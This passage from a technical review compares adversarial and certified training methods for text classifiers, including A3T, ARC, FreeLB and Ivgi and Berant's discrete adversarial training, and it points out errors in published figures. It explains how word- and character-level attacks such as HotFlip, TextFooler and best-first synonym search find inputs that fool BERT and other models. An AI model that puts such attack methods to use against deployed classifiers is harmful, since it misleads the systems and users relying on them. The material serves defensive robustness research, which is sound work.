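The user has to decide which changes to search and which to bound, though the language makes the split easy to carry out because it lists each kind of change separately. Bounded changes must preserve length, so of the four character changes in the experiments, only swaps and adjacent-key substitutions could go in either group, which leaves four possible splits. Someone who defines a new length-preserving change would have to try both options or guess.

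The network's first layer must also be affine, as convolutional and ordinary linear layers are. Like Huang and colleagues, A3T bounds this layer's outputs by checking only the corners of the stretched hull. This works because an affine function reaches its extremes over a hull at the corners. For other functions, checking only the corners can miss an extreme. For example, x(1 − x) is 0 at both ends of the interval from 0 to 1 but 0.25 in the middle.

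The convolutional networks in the A3T experiments meet this requirement. A network that starts with an LSTM does not, because an LSTM multiplies varying numbers together and passes them through curved functions. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues list A3T as a method that handles any kind of change but doesn't cover LSTMs or produce certificates.

### Bounding changes of length

That paper introduced ARC (abstract recursive certification), which computes interval bounds even for deletions and insertions. ARC uses the fact that an LSTM updates its state, a list of numbers, as it reads each word, and that each update depends only on the previous state and that word. The number of words the attacker has already deleted therefore matters only through its effect on the state.

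In the phrase "to the movie", suppose the attacker may delete "to" or "the" and may replace "movie" with "film" or "movies". With at most one deletion and one replacement, there are nine versions. ARC goes through the original words in order and groups the altered texts by how many changes of each kind they contain so far. After two words, the texts with one deletion are "to" and "the". ARC encloses their two states in one interval and processes "movie" once from that interval, which covers both "to movie" and "the movie".

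The amount of computation ARC saves grows quickly with text length. Suppose a 100-word text has 40 stop words and 30 other words with one synonym each, and the attacker may make up to two deletions and up to two substitutions. There are up to 821 × 466 = 382,586 versions, and reading each one separately would take tens of millions of LSTM steps. ARC tracks only nine groups, one for each combination of zero, one or two deletions with zero, one or two substitutions, and needs at most about 1,800 steps.

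Merging states makes the bounds looser. If one text gives a state between 1 and 2 and another gives a state between 10 and 12, the merged interval runs from 1 to 12, although neither text gives a state between 2 and 10. But ARC never discards a text, so its bound is never below the true worst-case loss. Training with ARC therefore needs no search group and no manual split, and the same calculation can certify the trained network.

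Transformers, the networks behind current language models, present another difficulty because they usually attach a position code to each word, so deleting one word changes the codes of all the later ones. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, extended certification to decoder-only transformers, which process each word using only that word and the ones before it. They showed that a one-layer network of this kind is equivalent to a two-layer recurrent network. Their method, ARC-Tran, uses this equivalence and tracks the position codes, so it can handle edits that change the text's length as well as substitutions.

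SABR, a later training method for image classifiers, also combines search with bounds. Yuhao Zhang writes on his project page that SABR adopted the idea of decomposing the perturbation space. SABR searches the attacker's allowed range for a damaging image, then computes interval bounds over a small box around that image. It applies both techniques to the same pixel changes, whereas A3T uses search for some kinds of change and bounds for others. Like A3T, SABR computes bounds for only part of what the attacker can do, so its training loss is not a guaranteed upper bound either.

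## The three methods compared under mixed word changes and typos

To test whether dividing the work helps, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers with five methods: ordinary training, random augmentation, HotFlip and the two versions of A3T. They then tested the classifiers against attacks that combine two or three kinds of change. They used three such combinations on each of three classifiers, which gave nine settings.

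### The networks and the attackers

All three classifiers were small convolutional networks. The two for SST2 copied the designs of Huang and colleagues. The AG News network had 64 filters, each ten characters wide, and took at most the first 300 characters of an item as input. The word-level network used fixed, pretrained word vectors, while the character-level networks learned their own vectors.

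The attacker could make up to two changes of each kind, or one of each kind on character-level SST2. A letter could change only to the character on one neighbouring key, and a word only to its closest synonym in PPDB with the same part of speech. The stop words were "and", "the", "a", "to" and "of". One successful attack made an ordinarily trained network classify a science story as world news by changing its opening to "yk. compnay wins granf to st8dy peptides". Another made a positive sentence register as negative by changing "a dream cast" to "a dreaming casting", which is unidiomatic but still reads as praise.

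On AG News, the attacker could alter only the first 35 characters when the changes included swaps, and only the first 30 when they included deletions or insertions. This limit kept the number of possible versions small enough to enumerate. Two swaps and two adjacent-key typos can produce up to 282,155 versions of an item within 35 characters, but almost two billion within 300. The AG News results therefore cover only typos in the first few words of an item, and typos throughout the text could do more damage.

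### Exhaustive accuracy in the nine settings

The table gives the percentage of test texts that each network classified correctly in every allowed version:

| Classifier | Changes allowed | Ordinary | Random | HotFlip | A3T(HotFlip) | A3T(search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News characters | Swaps, adjacent keys | 60.1 | 68.2 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| | Deletions, adjacent keys | 62.5 | 69.4 | 82.7 | 85.7 | 86.2 |
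| | Insertions, adjacent keys | 59.0 | 69.7 | 82.6 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| SST2 words | Stop-word deletions, synonyms | 64.4 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| | Duplications, synonyms | 47.9 | 49.7 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 62.7 |
| | All three word changes | 42.4 | 46.2 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 59.8 |
| SST2 characters | Swap, adjacent key | 23.0 | 28.2 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 48.7 |
| | Deletion, adjacent key | 25.8 | 29.3 | 38.0 | 32.9 | 44.8 |
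| | Insertion, adjacent key | 24.4 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 44.7 | 55.2 |

A3T(search) came first in all nine settings. On average, random augmentation gained 5.7 points over ordinary training, HotFlip training 13.6, A3T(HotFlip) 16.0 and A3T(search) 21.4.

On AG News, HotFlip training achieved most of the possible improvement. Under swaps and adjacent-key typos, the network trained with A3T(search) classified 86.9% of the unaltered items correctly and 86.8% correctly in every version, so it had almost no room to improve further. HotFlip training was only 1.9 points behind, or about 144 of the 7,600 test items.

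The differences are larger on SST2, but so is the drop in clean accuracy. With all three word changes, A3T(search) raised exhaustive accuracy from 42.4% to 59.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.7%. It lost between 4.5 and 6.8 points of clean accuracy on SST2 characters, but none on average on AG News.

HotFlip attacks and exhaustive checking rank HotFlip training and A3T(search) differently. When the attacker could insert one character and mistype another in an SST2 sentence, the HotFlip-trained network scored 70.4% under a HotFlip attack and the A3T(search) network scored 65.0%. When every version the attacker could produce was checked, their accuracies were 33.4% and 55.2%. In the other two SST2 character settings, HotFlip training also scored higher under the HotFlip attack and lower under exhaustive checking.

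A3T(HotFlip) did worse than plain HotFlip training in one setting, where the attacker could delete one character of an SST2 sentence and mistype another. The gap was 5.1 points, or about 93 sentences. A deletion shifts every later character, so HotFlip's estimates may have led to poor choices of text for the interval step. A3T(search) used true losses and scored 44.8%, which fits that explanation. But an insertion also shifts every later character, and A3T(HotFlip) beat HotFlip training by 11.3 points in the insertion setting. Some of this difference may be chance, since there is only one figure per method and no measure of variation between runs.

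### Errors in the published figures

The published accuracies for one swap and one adjacent-key typo on SST2, 48.7% and 23.0%, differ by 25.7 points, but the gain printed beside them is 15.7. The conference copy, *Robustness to String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, has the same mismatch. Zhang and colleagues report that A3T(search) gains an average of 20.3 points over ordinary training, 14.6 over random augmentation and 6.7 over HotFlip training. These averages follow from the printed gain of 15.7, and using 25.7 instead raises them to 21.4, 15.7 and 7.8.

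The misprint could also be in the accuracy. A score of 38.7% would match the printed gain and all three published averages. A3T(search) would still come first in that setting, but its lead over HotFlip training would shrink from 13.9 to 3.9 points.

The paper's main results also seem to mislabel one row. They list the row above for duplications and synonyms as stop-word deletions and duplications. But the appendix gives the same five accuracies for duplications and synonyms, and the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues also lists the 57.7% for A3T(HotFlip) under that combination. The label matters because neither deletions nor duplications preserve length. If the main results' label were correct, A3T would have had nothing to bound, and A3T(HotFlip) would have amounted to HotFlip training.

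### Intervals without any search

Swaps and adjacent-key typos both preserve the length of a text, so interval training can cover them without a search. Zhang and colleagues tried this on both datasets:

| Training | AG News, exhaustive | SST2 characters, clean | SST2 characters, exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 86.9% | 58.8% | 47.0% |
| A3T(HotFlip) | 86.4% | 73.6% | 35.2% |
| A3T(search) | 86.8% | 70.2% | 48.7% |

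The three methods perform almost equally on AG News, so dividing the changes between search and bounds brought no benefit there. Intervals may have worked well because the attacker could change only the start of each item, which left the vectors for the rest fixed.

Zhang and colleagues write that the 47.0% reached with intervals alone on SST2 is much lower than the exhaustive accuracy of both A3T versions, but by their own figures it is 11.8 points higher than A3T(HotFlip) and 1.7 points lower than A3T(search). If the true score for A3T(search) was 38.7%, intervals alone beat both versions.

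The case for A3T in this setting rests on clean accuracy. The network trained only on intervals classified 58.8% of the original sentences correctly, while guessing between the two labels would get about half right. Of the sentences each network classified correctly as written, 80% stayed correct in every version for the interval-trained network, compared with 69% for A3T(search) and 48% for A3T(HotFlip). Despite this consistency, the interval-trained network's clean accuracy is too low for it to be of much use.

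### Larger budgets than in training

The word-level networks trained with budgets of two also faced attackers with other budgets. Enumeration was still feasible for words: a 56-word sentence has at most 68,002 versions with up to four stop-word deletions and two synonyms. Each cell below shows exhaustive accuracy as one budget rose from one to four while the other stayed at two:

| Budget that rose | Budget that stayed at two | Ordinary | Random | HotFlip | A3T(HotFlip) | A3T(search) |
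|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-word deletions | Synonyms | 66.0 → 63.8 | 67.0 → 65.3 | 69.7 → 67.9 | 71.3 → 69.7 | 72.0 → 70.9 |
| Synonyms | Stop-word deletions | 68.4 → 62.9 | 69.5 → 63.9 | 71.0 → 66.8 | 71.6 → 69.5 | 72.4 → 71.0 |
| Duplications | Synonyms | 57.2 → 38.7 | 59.0 → 41.2 | 64.8 → 47.3 | 66.2 → 48.8 | 68.3 → 56.9 |

Extra deletions hardly mattered for any method, probably because the list of stop words is short. A sentence with only two stop words gains no new versions when the budget rises from two deletions to four. Duplication has no such limit, because the attacker can repeat any word. A 20-word sentence has 20 versions with one repeated word and 6,195 with up to four.

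Every network lost a lot of accuracy to duplications. A3T(search) lost 11.4 points and A3T(HotFlip) lost 17.4, almost the same as HotFlip training. The lead of A3T(search) over HotFlip training grew from 3.5 points with one duplication to 9.6 with four. The bounds covered only synonyms, so the extra resistance to duplications probably came from the exact search.

For synonyms, which A3T did bound, both versions lost fewer points than HotFlip training (2.1 and 1.4, compared with 4.2). This is the best sign in the word experiments that the interval step had an effect of its own.

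### What the comparison can separate

The two versions of A3T use the same bounds and schedule and differ only in how they search. A3T(search) scored 5.4 points higher on average than the other, about two-thirds of its lead over HotFlip training. The gain was at most one point on AG News and more than ten points in every SST2 character setting. Better search therefore seems to account for more of the improvement than the bounds do, although no run used exact search without the bounds.

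A3T(HotFlip) and HotFlip training search in the same way, so comparing them should show what the bounds add. A3T(HotFlip) led by 2.4 points on average, with results ranging from 5.1 points behind to 11.3 ahead. The two methods may also have used different schedules, so the difference may not be due to the bounds alone.

Zhang and colleagues write in the main text that A3T and all the augmentation baselines used a curriculum. The appendix, however, gives this loss for random augmentation and HotFlip training:

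(loss on the original text) + (loss on the altered text)

The two terms have fixed, equal weights. Only A3T has a weight λ that increases during training. If the appendix is right, HotFlip training gave altered texts their full weight from the first step, while A3T let the network learn the ordinary task first.

No run changes only the schedule, so its effect is unknown. Jia and colleagues compared schedules for interval training and found that gradually enlarging the intervals helped, but gradually raising the weight as well added no further benefit. HotFlip training has no intervals to enlarge, so a curriculum might help it little. A HotFlip run with the rising weight would have shown whether it does.

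It is also unclear how much training time the extra accuracy takes, because Zhang and colleagues give no training times. An exact search runs the network on as many as 563 texts for up to two swaps in 35 characters, and as many as 211 for up to two duplications in a 20-word sentence. HotFlip needs only a few forward and backward passes. Both versions then compute interval bounds for the two texts they keep. Zhang and colleagues recommend the HotFlip version when the search group is large, but in their experiments that version lost most of the advantage over HotFlip training.

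### Shared prefixes and joined intervals in ARC

Unlike A3T, ARC works on LSTMs and can certify the networks it trains. Zhang and colleagues keep the computation manageable by reusing the states that several altered versions of a text share.

Versions that begin with the same words put the LSTM in the same state, so ARC computes that state once and stores it. Let H(j, c) be the set of states the LSTM can reach after dealing with the first j words of the original, where c records the number of changes of each kind. Every state in this set arises in one of two ways:

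- The attacker left word j alone. The LSTM starts from a state in H(j − 1, c) and reads word j.
- A change of kind k replaced the last s words with t new ones. The LSTM starts from a state in H(j − s, c with one fewer change of kind k) and reads the t new words.

A stop-word deletion has s = 1 and t = 0, so the LSTM processes no words and keeps its state. A synonym substitution has s = 1 and t = 1, a duplication has s = 1 and t = 2, and a swap of two words has s = 2 and t = 2.

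If an attacker may repeat one word in "very good film", the first two words can become "very very good" or "very good good". ARC computes the state for "very very good" by starting from the stored state for "very very" and reading "good". For "very good good", it starts from the stored state for "very" and reads "good" twice.

Storing states avoids repeated work, but allowing up to two duplications in a 40-word sentence still produces 821 final states, so ARC also joins the states in each group into intervals. The number of LSTM steps then grows in proportion to the text length, the number of kinds of change, and the product of the budgets.

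ARC needs small additions to handle two other networks. A Bi-LSTM reads a text forwards and backwards, so ARC repeats the calculation on the reversed text with reversed rules. A Tree-LSTM follows the grammatical structure of a sentence and computes each phrase's state from the states of its two parts. If a phrase contains two changes, both may be in the left part, both in the right, or one in each, so ARC has to cover all three cases.

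### How ARC compares with the other methods

The 2021 experiments used the same film-review sentences, with up to two changes of each kind. The Tree-LSTM had to choose among five grades of sentiment instead of two labels, which explains its lower scores. The first four columns of figures are exhaustive accuracies, and the last is the certified accuracy of the ARC-trained network:

| Network | Changes allowed | Ordinary | Random | HotFlip | ARC | ARC, certified |
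|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Deletions, synonyms | 68.9 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| | Duplications, synonyms | 55.1 | 61.5 | 62.0 | 64.0 | 55.4 |
| | Deletions, duplications | 65.2 | 68.3 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 69.4 |
| Tree-LSTM | Deletions, synonyms | 33.8 | 36.4 | 38.4 | 41.9 | 30.9 |
| | Duplications, synonyms | 17.9 | 23.0 | 29.0 | 37.6 | 17.1 |
| | Deletions, duplications | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 |
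| Bi-LSTM | Deletions, synonyms | 68.0 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 70.9 |
| | Duplications, synonyms | 56.1 | 59.1 | 55.5 | 66.4 | 59.8 |
| | Deletions, duplications | 65.5 | 68.6 | 55.7 | 71.8 | 66.2 |

ARC had the highest exhaustive accuracy every time, beating HotFlip training by 6.8 points on average. Its clean accuracy was usually two to four points lower than with ordinary training. Certification worked almost only for networks trained with ARC; certified accuracy never exceeded 9.2% with the other three methods.

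HotFlip training lost the advantage over random augmentation it had with convolutional networks. On the LSTM, the two methods were within half a point of each other in all three settings. On the Bi-LSTM with deletions and duplications, HotFlip training reached 55.7% accuracy, 12.9 points below random augmentation and 9.8 below ordinary training. Testing only with a HotFlip attack would have missed this drop, because accuracy under that attack rose from 72.5% with ordinary training to 79.1% with HotFlip training.

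Zhang and colleagues don't explain this result. The network may have learned to make its gradients misleading, as Tramèr and colleagues found with image classifiers. Gradient-based estimates are already less reliable for deletions and duplications, which shift the later words. On the Tree-LSTM, HotFlip training was still 2.0 to 6.0 points better than random augmentation.

ARC's training schedule also gave it an advantage. Only ARC used a curriculum. For the LSTM and Bi-LSTM, it raised the weight on the bound and the size of the synonym intervals over 16 epochs, then trained for eight more at full strength. Zhang and colleagues also tuned ARC's final weight for this table. The other methods stopped early when they no longer improved. As with A3T, the comparison can't show how much of the lead came from the schedule.

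Another test used changes typical of film reviews. The attacker could replace "this is" with "it's" or "the movie" with "this film", shorten "one of the most" to "the most", repeat an exclamation or question mark, and substitute two synonyms. On the LSTM, ARC reached 77.1% exhaustive accuracy, compared with 72.9% for HotFlip training, 71.7% for random augmentation and 71.0% for ordinary training.

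### ARC and A3T on equal terms

Zhang and colleagues report that ARC trains more robust networks than A3T. With deletions and synonyms, exhaustive accuracy was 77.0% for ARC and 70.2% for A3T(HotFlip). With duplications and synonyms, it was 64.0% for ARC and 57.7% for A3T(HotFlip). But ARC trained an LSTM and A3T trained a convolutional network, and the LSTM was already more robust after ordinary training, by 4.5 points in the first setting and 7.2 in the second.

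Relative to each network's own starting point, ARC gained more than A3T(HotFlip) with deletions and synonyms, 8.1 points compared with 5.8. With duplications and synonyms, ARC gained 8.9 points, less than A3T(HotFlip) at 9.8 and A3T(search) at 14.8.

A fairer test of dividing the changes appears in the appendix to the 2021 paper, where Zhang and colleagues trained the same LSTM with different divisions. They bounded some changes with ARC and searched over the rest by trying them all:

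| Changes bounded | Changes searched | Clean | Exhaustive | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions, synonyms | None | 82.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Synonyms | Deletions | 81.4% | 75.8% | 71.1% |
| Deletions | Synonyms | 83.2% | 68.6% | 15.1% |
| Duplications, synonyms | None | 80.2% | 64.0% | 55.4% |
| Synonyms | Duplications | 83.0% | 65.4% | 48.8% |
| Duplications | Synonyms | 82.6% | 66.7% | 15.9% |

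When the attacker could delete stop words, bounding all the changes worked best. Searching over synonyms and bounding only deletions gave 68.6%, no better than ordinary training. When the attacker could duplicate words, both versions that searched over one kind of change and bounded the other beat full bounding in clean and exhaustive accuracy. Searching over synonyms gave the best exhaustive accuracy, but A3T always bounds synonym substitutions instead.

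The best division therefore depends on the attacker, and a bad choice can lose more than eight points. Certified accuracy was highest with full bounding in both cases. The training loss makes this expected, since nothing in it keeps synonym intervals narrow unless the network trains on them.

### How much the certificates capture

The LSTM trained with ARC against two duplications and two synonym substitutions was also tested with budgets of one to five of each. As the budget grew, its certified accuracy fell from 63.7% to 41.7%, while its accuracy under HotFlip fell only from 71.2% to 67.6%. Enumeration was possible up to a budget of three, where exhaustive accuracy was 61.9%. A larger budget allows more changes and so cannot raise exhaustive accuracy, which must therefore lie between 41.7% and 61.9% at a budget of five. At that budget, a single sentence could have about ten billion versions,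 yet certifying the whole test set took 3.6 minutes on average on one graphics processor.

ARC's intervals are much looser for networks that weren't trained on them. Zhang and colleagues compared ARC with POPQORN, an earlier certification method for LSTMs, on 100 sentences with up to three synonyms. For a normally trained network, ARC certified 5% of the sentences and POPQORN certified 28%. For the ARC-trained network, ARC certified 67% and POPQORN 22%, partly because POPQORN crashed on 45% of the sentences. ARC took 0.17 seconds per sentence and POPQORN took 12.7 minutes.

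The clearest example of a robust network without certificates comes from whole IMDB reviews and a Bi-LSTM. Here the attacker could only substitute synonyms. ARC competed with the interval training of Jia and colleagues and with ASCC, a 2021 method that uses gradients to search the convex hull around each word's synonyms. Both of those methods train for an unlimited number of substitutions, whereas ARC trained a separate network for each budget:

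| Training | Clean, budget 1 / 2 | Exhaustive, budget 1 / 2 | Certified, budget 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training (Jia and colleagues) | 76.8% / 76.8% | 71.0% / 68.3% | 67.0% / 64.8% |
| ASCC | 82.8% / 82.8% | 81.5% / 80.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| ARC | 87.7% / 86.3% | 82.6% / 78.2% | 77.8% / 71.0% |

ARC's clean accuracy was about ten points higher than that of interval training, which covered far more substitutions than the test allowed. ASCC had no certified reviews, yet it had the highest exhaustive accuracy of the three with two substitutions. Like interval methods, ASCC trained on a continuous region, since its search covered points between the synonyms' vectors as well as the synonyms themselves, but it did not compute an upper bound on the loss.

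## What random sampling and search cost on pretrained transformers

The networks in the experiments above had few layers and learned each task from scratch. Many text classifiers instead start from a pretrained transformer such as BERT, which has learned general patterns from a large body of text. Developers then adapt it to the task, a step called fine-tuning. Interval bounds become too loose across a transformer's many layers, so defences for these models mostly train on altered texts or noisy word vectors. Each run of such a model takes a lot of computation, and some defences need hundreds of times as many runs as others.

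Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, measured both robustness and training time. They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews and RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The attacker could replace up to 10% of a text's words, rounded up, with listed synonyms. Ivgi and Berant excluded substitutions that changed the part of speech, made the text much less predictable to the language model GPT-2, or changed the meaning too much according to a similarity model.

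| Dataset | Average words | Replaceable words | Estimated variants per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.9 | 2.7 | 27.7 |
| BoolQ | 97.7 | 38.7 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| IMDB | 242.4 | 97.3 | 2.3 × 10^64 |

Twenty-five graduate students also labeled original and attacked texts. Their accuracy fell from 98.0% to 96.0% on IMDB and from 89.0% to 83.5% on BoolQ. Some of the models' apparent failures on BoolQ may therefore have occurred because the attack made the correct answer unclear.

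### Making altered texts before or during training

Offline augmentation with a search takes three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the original texts.
2. Attack that model on every training text, and add the altered texts to the training set with their original labels.
3. Fine-tune a new model on the enlarged set.

The altered texts exploit the first model's weaknesses, which the second model may not share. Online augmentation instead attacks the current model throughout training. In these experiments, each batch was half original texts and half newly attacked ones.

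The offline and online approaches can also both use random variants. The offline version adds between 1 and 12 random variants of each text without running the model to choose them. The online version draws 1,000 random variants, runs the current model on all of them, and trains on the one that gives the correct label the lowest probability. It therefore searches the perturbation space, even though its candidates are random.

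Ivgi and Berant also tested FreeLB, which adds noise to word vectors, like the method of Miyato and colleagues, but takes several gradient steps per batch instead of one. The perturbed vectors don't have to match real words, so FreeLB needs only a few gradient steps instead of hundreds of trial substitutions.

### How best-first search spends its budget

At each step, a greedy search tries every allowed substitution and keeps the best. An average IMDB review has 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, so one step takes about 350 runs of the model. A limit of 1,000 runs would be enough for only two full steps, although the attacker may change 25 words.

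Ivgi and Berant's search first picks a position and then a word for it, which takes about 97 + 4 = 101 runs per step and allows nine steps. In practice, it scores each position by replacing the word there with a random synonym. The basic version of this idea uses a mask symbol instead, but that measures how much the model relies on the word, and the attacker needs to know how much the exact wording matters.

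The search also keeps a list of the texts it has tried and always continues from the one with the lowest probability for the correct label. In an example from the paper, one substitution lowers that probability to 0.60 and another lowers it to 0.65, but only the second leads to texts below 0.5. A greedy search would follow the first and fail, while best-first search can return to the second once further changes to the first stop lowering the probability.

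TextFooler, an earlier attack, ranks the words once and then replaces them in that order. This uses fewer runs, but the ranking may be out of date after the first few substitutions.

### Accuracy and training time on IMDB

Ivgi and Berant attacked each test text with both best-first search and TextFooler, with a budget of 2,000 runs, and counted it as correct only if both attacks failed. They call the result robust accuracy, but it is a form of attack accuracy. The last column below divides the gain over ordinary training by the extra training time, where 1 is the time for ordinary fine-tuning:

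| Training | Attack accuracy | Training time | Points gained per extra unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2% | 1 | – |
| 1 random variant, offline | 50.3% | 1.5 | 18 |
| FreeLB | 62.5% | 1.8 | 27 |
| 4 random variants, offline | 57.0% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 random variants, offline | 60.9% | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| 12 random variants, offline | 60.1% | 11.5 | 1.8 |
| TextFooler, offline | 49.0% | 56.1 | 0.14 |
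| Best-first search, offline | 54.3% | 60.0 | 0.22 |
| TextFooler, online | 67.4% | 58.0 | 0.46 |
| Worst of 1,000 random variants, online | 68.5% | 249.3 | 0.11 |
| Best-first search, online | 78.9% | 270.7 | 0.14 |

Online best-first search was the most robust method by more than ten points. If ordinary fine-tuning took an hour, FreeLB would take less than two hours and online best-first search would take more than 11 days. Online best-first search was 16.4 points more robust than FreeLB, a gain of about 0.06 points per extra hour. None of the methods reduced clean accuracy, which stayed between 93.4% and 94.2%.

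Eight random variants gave better results than one variant found by offline best-first search, in less than a seventh of the time. The random variants expose the model to many different substitutions, while the one found by search targets a single weak point in an earlier version of the model.

Moving the same search online raised accuracy by 18.4 points for TextFooler and 24.6 for best-first search. Ivgi and Berant attribute this to attacks that adapt to the model as it changes. But online training attacked each text once in each of three epochs, so it also produced three altered texts for every one offline. Increasing the number of random variants from one to four added 6.7 points without any adaptation, so part of the online gain may come from seeing more texts. An offline run with three attacked versions of each text would help separate the two effects.

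The number of attacks also explains most of the running time. An offline attack runs once per text, so it should take about a third as long as three online attacks. TextFooler fits this on BoolQ, where it takes 8.6 offline and 28.1 online, but its two times on IMDB are almost equal. The offline IMDB time of 56.1 may therefore be too high, though even at a third of that, offline TextFooler would gain less per unit of time than random variants.

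The IMDB figures for the faster methods are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of one or two points, so FreeLB's 1.6-point lead over eight random variants could easily be chance. Ivgi and Berant ran the offline searches and all the online methods only once on IMDB because these took so long, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 18 and 25 points.

### A different order on BoolQ and almost none on SST-2

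Ivgi and Berant conclude that methods based on searching for real words far outperform FreeLB. On IMDB, that was true only of online search, since FreeLB scored higher than every offline method at a fraction of the cost of offline search. The other two datasets fit their conclusion better. Each cell gives attack accuracy, followed by training time:

| Training | SST-2 | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5% / 1 | 50.0% / 1 |
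| FreeLB | 82.1% / 1.8 | 55.8% / 3.9 |
| 4 random variants, offline | 83.6% / 3.8 | 58.4% / 5.1 |
| 8 random variants, offline | 83.3% / 5.4 | 61.3% / 9.3 |
| 12 random variants, offline | 84.2% / 6.3 | 63.0% / 13.2 |
| TextFooler, offline | 83.5% / 3.0 | 61.5% / 8.6 |
| Best-first search, offline | 84.6% / 5.4 | 62.3% / 63.2 |
| TextFooler, online | 84.0% / 3.9 | 65.3% / 28.1 |
| Worst of 1,000 random variants, online | 84.9% / 14.8 | 66.0% / 280.4 |
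| Best-first search, online | 85.3% / 21.1 | 68.7% / 215.9 |

On BoolQ, FreeLB gained less than four random variants did, but both gained about two points per extra unit of time. Offline search with TextFooler also looks better on this dataset, where it matched eight random variants in slightly less time. The tenfold saving that Ivgi and Berant report for random sampling therefore depends on the search method and the dataset.

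On SST-2, every method that trained on several random variants or used a search finished within two points of the others, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7. A better search could add little because the average text has only about 28 variants, and a text of ten words or fewer allows only one substitution. With 28 equally likely variants, 12 random draws have about a 35% chance of including any particular one, and 1,000 draws are practically certain to include them all. The online methods were therefore close to training on the true worst case. The test attacks could also try nearly every variant, so attack accuracy on SST-2 is probably close to exhaustive accuracy.

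### Attacks that the models had not trained against

On IMDB, 2,000 trials cover almost none of the perturbation space, and the test used the same two attacks as the training. Ivgi and Berant therefore also tested the models against each attack separately, and added random sampling and a genetic attack of the kind Jia and colleagues used. The table gives attack accuracy on IMDB:

| Training | Random | TextFooler | Best-first | Genetic |
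|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.1% | 70.2% | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| Best-first search, offline | 75.4% | 76.9% | 58.6% | 64.1% |
| Worst of 1,000 random variants, online | 87.0% | 76.4% | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| TextFooler, online | 81.1% | 84.2% | 69.7% | 73.7% |
| Best-first search, online | 87.0% | 84.9% | 79.0% | 81.9% |

Online best-first search was at least as good as every other method under all four attacks, including the genetic attack, which no model had trained against. This is evidence that it made the model more robust in general, rather than only misleading one kind of search. Of the next two methods, training on the worst of 1,000 random variants did better against random and genetic attacks, while training on TextFooler did better against TextFooler.

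The table omits FreeLB, so FreeLB's 62.5% is based on only the two original attacks. Larger budgets would lower all the figures somewhat. With more than 2,000 runs, the best-first and genetic attacks kept finding new failures on IMDB, but the ranking of the attacks did not change.

Two BoolQ results for the model trained on the worst of 1,000 random variants are inconsistent. Its accuracy was 66.0% when best-first search and TextFooler both attacked it, but 60.1% under best-first search alone. Adding a second attack can't raise accuracy on the same model and texts. If 60.1% is correct, this method did worse on BoolQ than using 12 random variants, and took more than 20 times as much compute.

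### How far noise on word vectors can go

FreeLB's results depend heavily on how far the noise may move the vectors. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared it with other defences on BERT. The original FreeLB shrinks the noise whenever it exceeds a small limit. Li and colleagues removed the limit and took more steps, 10 on IMDB and 30 on AG News, and called the result FreeLB++. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler, which could change up to 10% of the words on IMDB and 30% on AG News:

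| Training | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 19.1% |
| Offline augmentation with an attack | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| FreeLB | 29.4% | 31.6% |
| FreeLB++ | 45.3% | 51.5% |

FreeLB again scored higher than offline augmentation on long film reviews but lower on a dataset with shorter texts. Text length could explain this, because one altered copy covers a smaller share of the possible attacks on a long review. Li and colleagues also point out that offline augmentation had an advantage because it requires knowing the attack in advance. Against BERT-Attack, which takes replacements from a language model, FreeLB was one point ahead on AG News.

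Ivgi and Berant had already removed the limit on the noise but used only four steps on IMDB, so their 62.5% may not be the best result possible with noise. Each extra step needs another forward and backward pass, so the best setting would also require more than 1.8 times the computation of ordinary training.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) combined word substitutions with noise in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*. They first showed how harmful attacked texts can be by training a model only on them. The model fit these texts almost perfectly but scored only about 15% on ordinary SST-2 sentences, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A likely reason is that all the texts had fooled the original model, so the new one could fit them by learning to give the opposite of the original's answer. When Zhu and colleagues undid the last substitution in each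 text, so that the original model classified it correctly again, the score rose to about 93%.

They then added these milder texts to the originals and trained with noise on both. Under TextBugger, an attack that changes words and characters, accuracy on SST-2 was 38.5% with ordinary training, 44.4% with the milder texts, 47.4% with FreeLB++ noise, and 53.8% with both. The combined gain of 15.3 points is close to the sum of the separate gains, so substitutions and noise seem to protect against partly different failures. The milder texts are generated in a single offline search, and later training runs can reuse them.

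### A cheaper attack for training

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) also reduces computation, by simplifying the search with a method called A2T. TextFooler finds the most important words by deleting each in turn and running the model again, which takes hundreds of runs on a long text. A2T ranks the words by the size of the loss gradient for each word vector, which it computes for all of them in one forward and one backward pass.

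A2T uses the gradient only to choose which positions to change. It then tries up to 20 similar words at each position and measures their actual effect. This avoids a problem with using gradient flips on BERT, which splits many words into several pieces, so a word and its replacement may have different numbers of pieces. For a split word, A2T averages the gradient over the pieces.

Ranking by gradient cut TextFooler's running time from 17,268 to 8,760 seconds, and a smaller model for checking similarity of meaning cut it to 5,988. Yoo and Qi also limit each training attack to 200 runs of the model and attack only some of the training texts. They generate new texts before each epoch rather than at each step, so A2T adapts to the model less often than fully online training. They give no total training time relative to ordinary fine-tuning, so A2T's training time can't be compared with that of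 the methods in the IMDB table.

For BERT, training with A2T lowered the success rates of these attacks:

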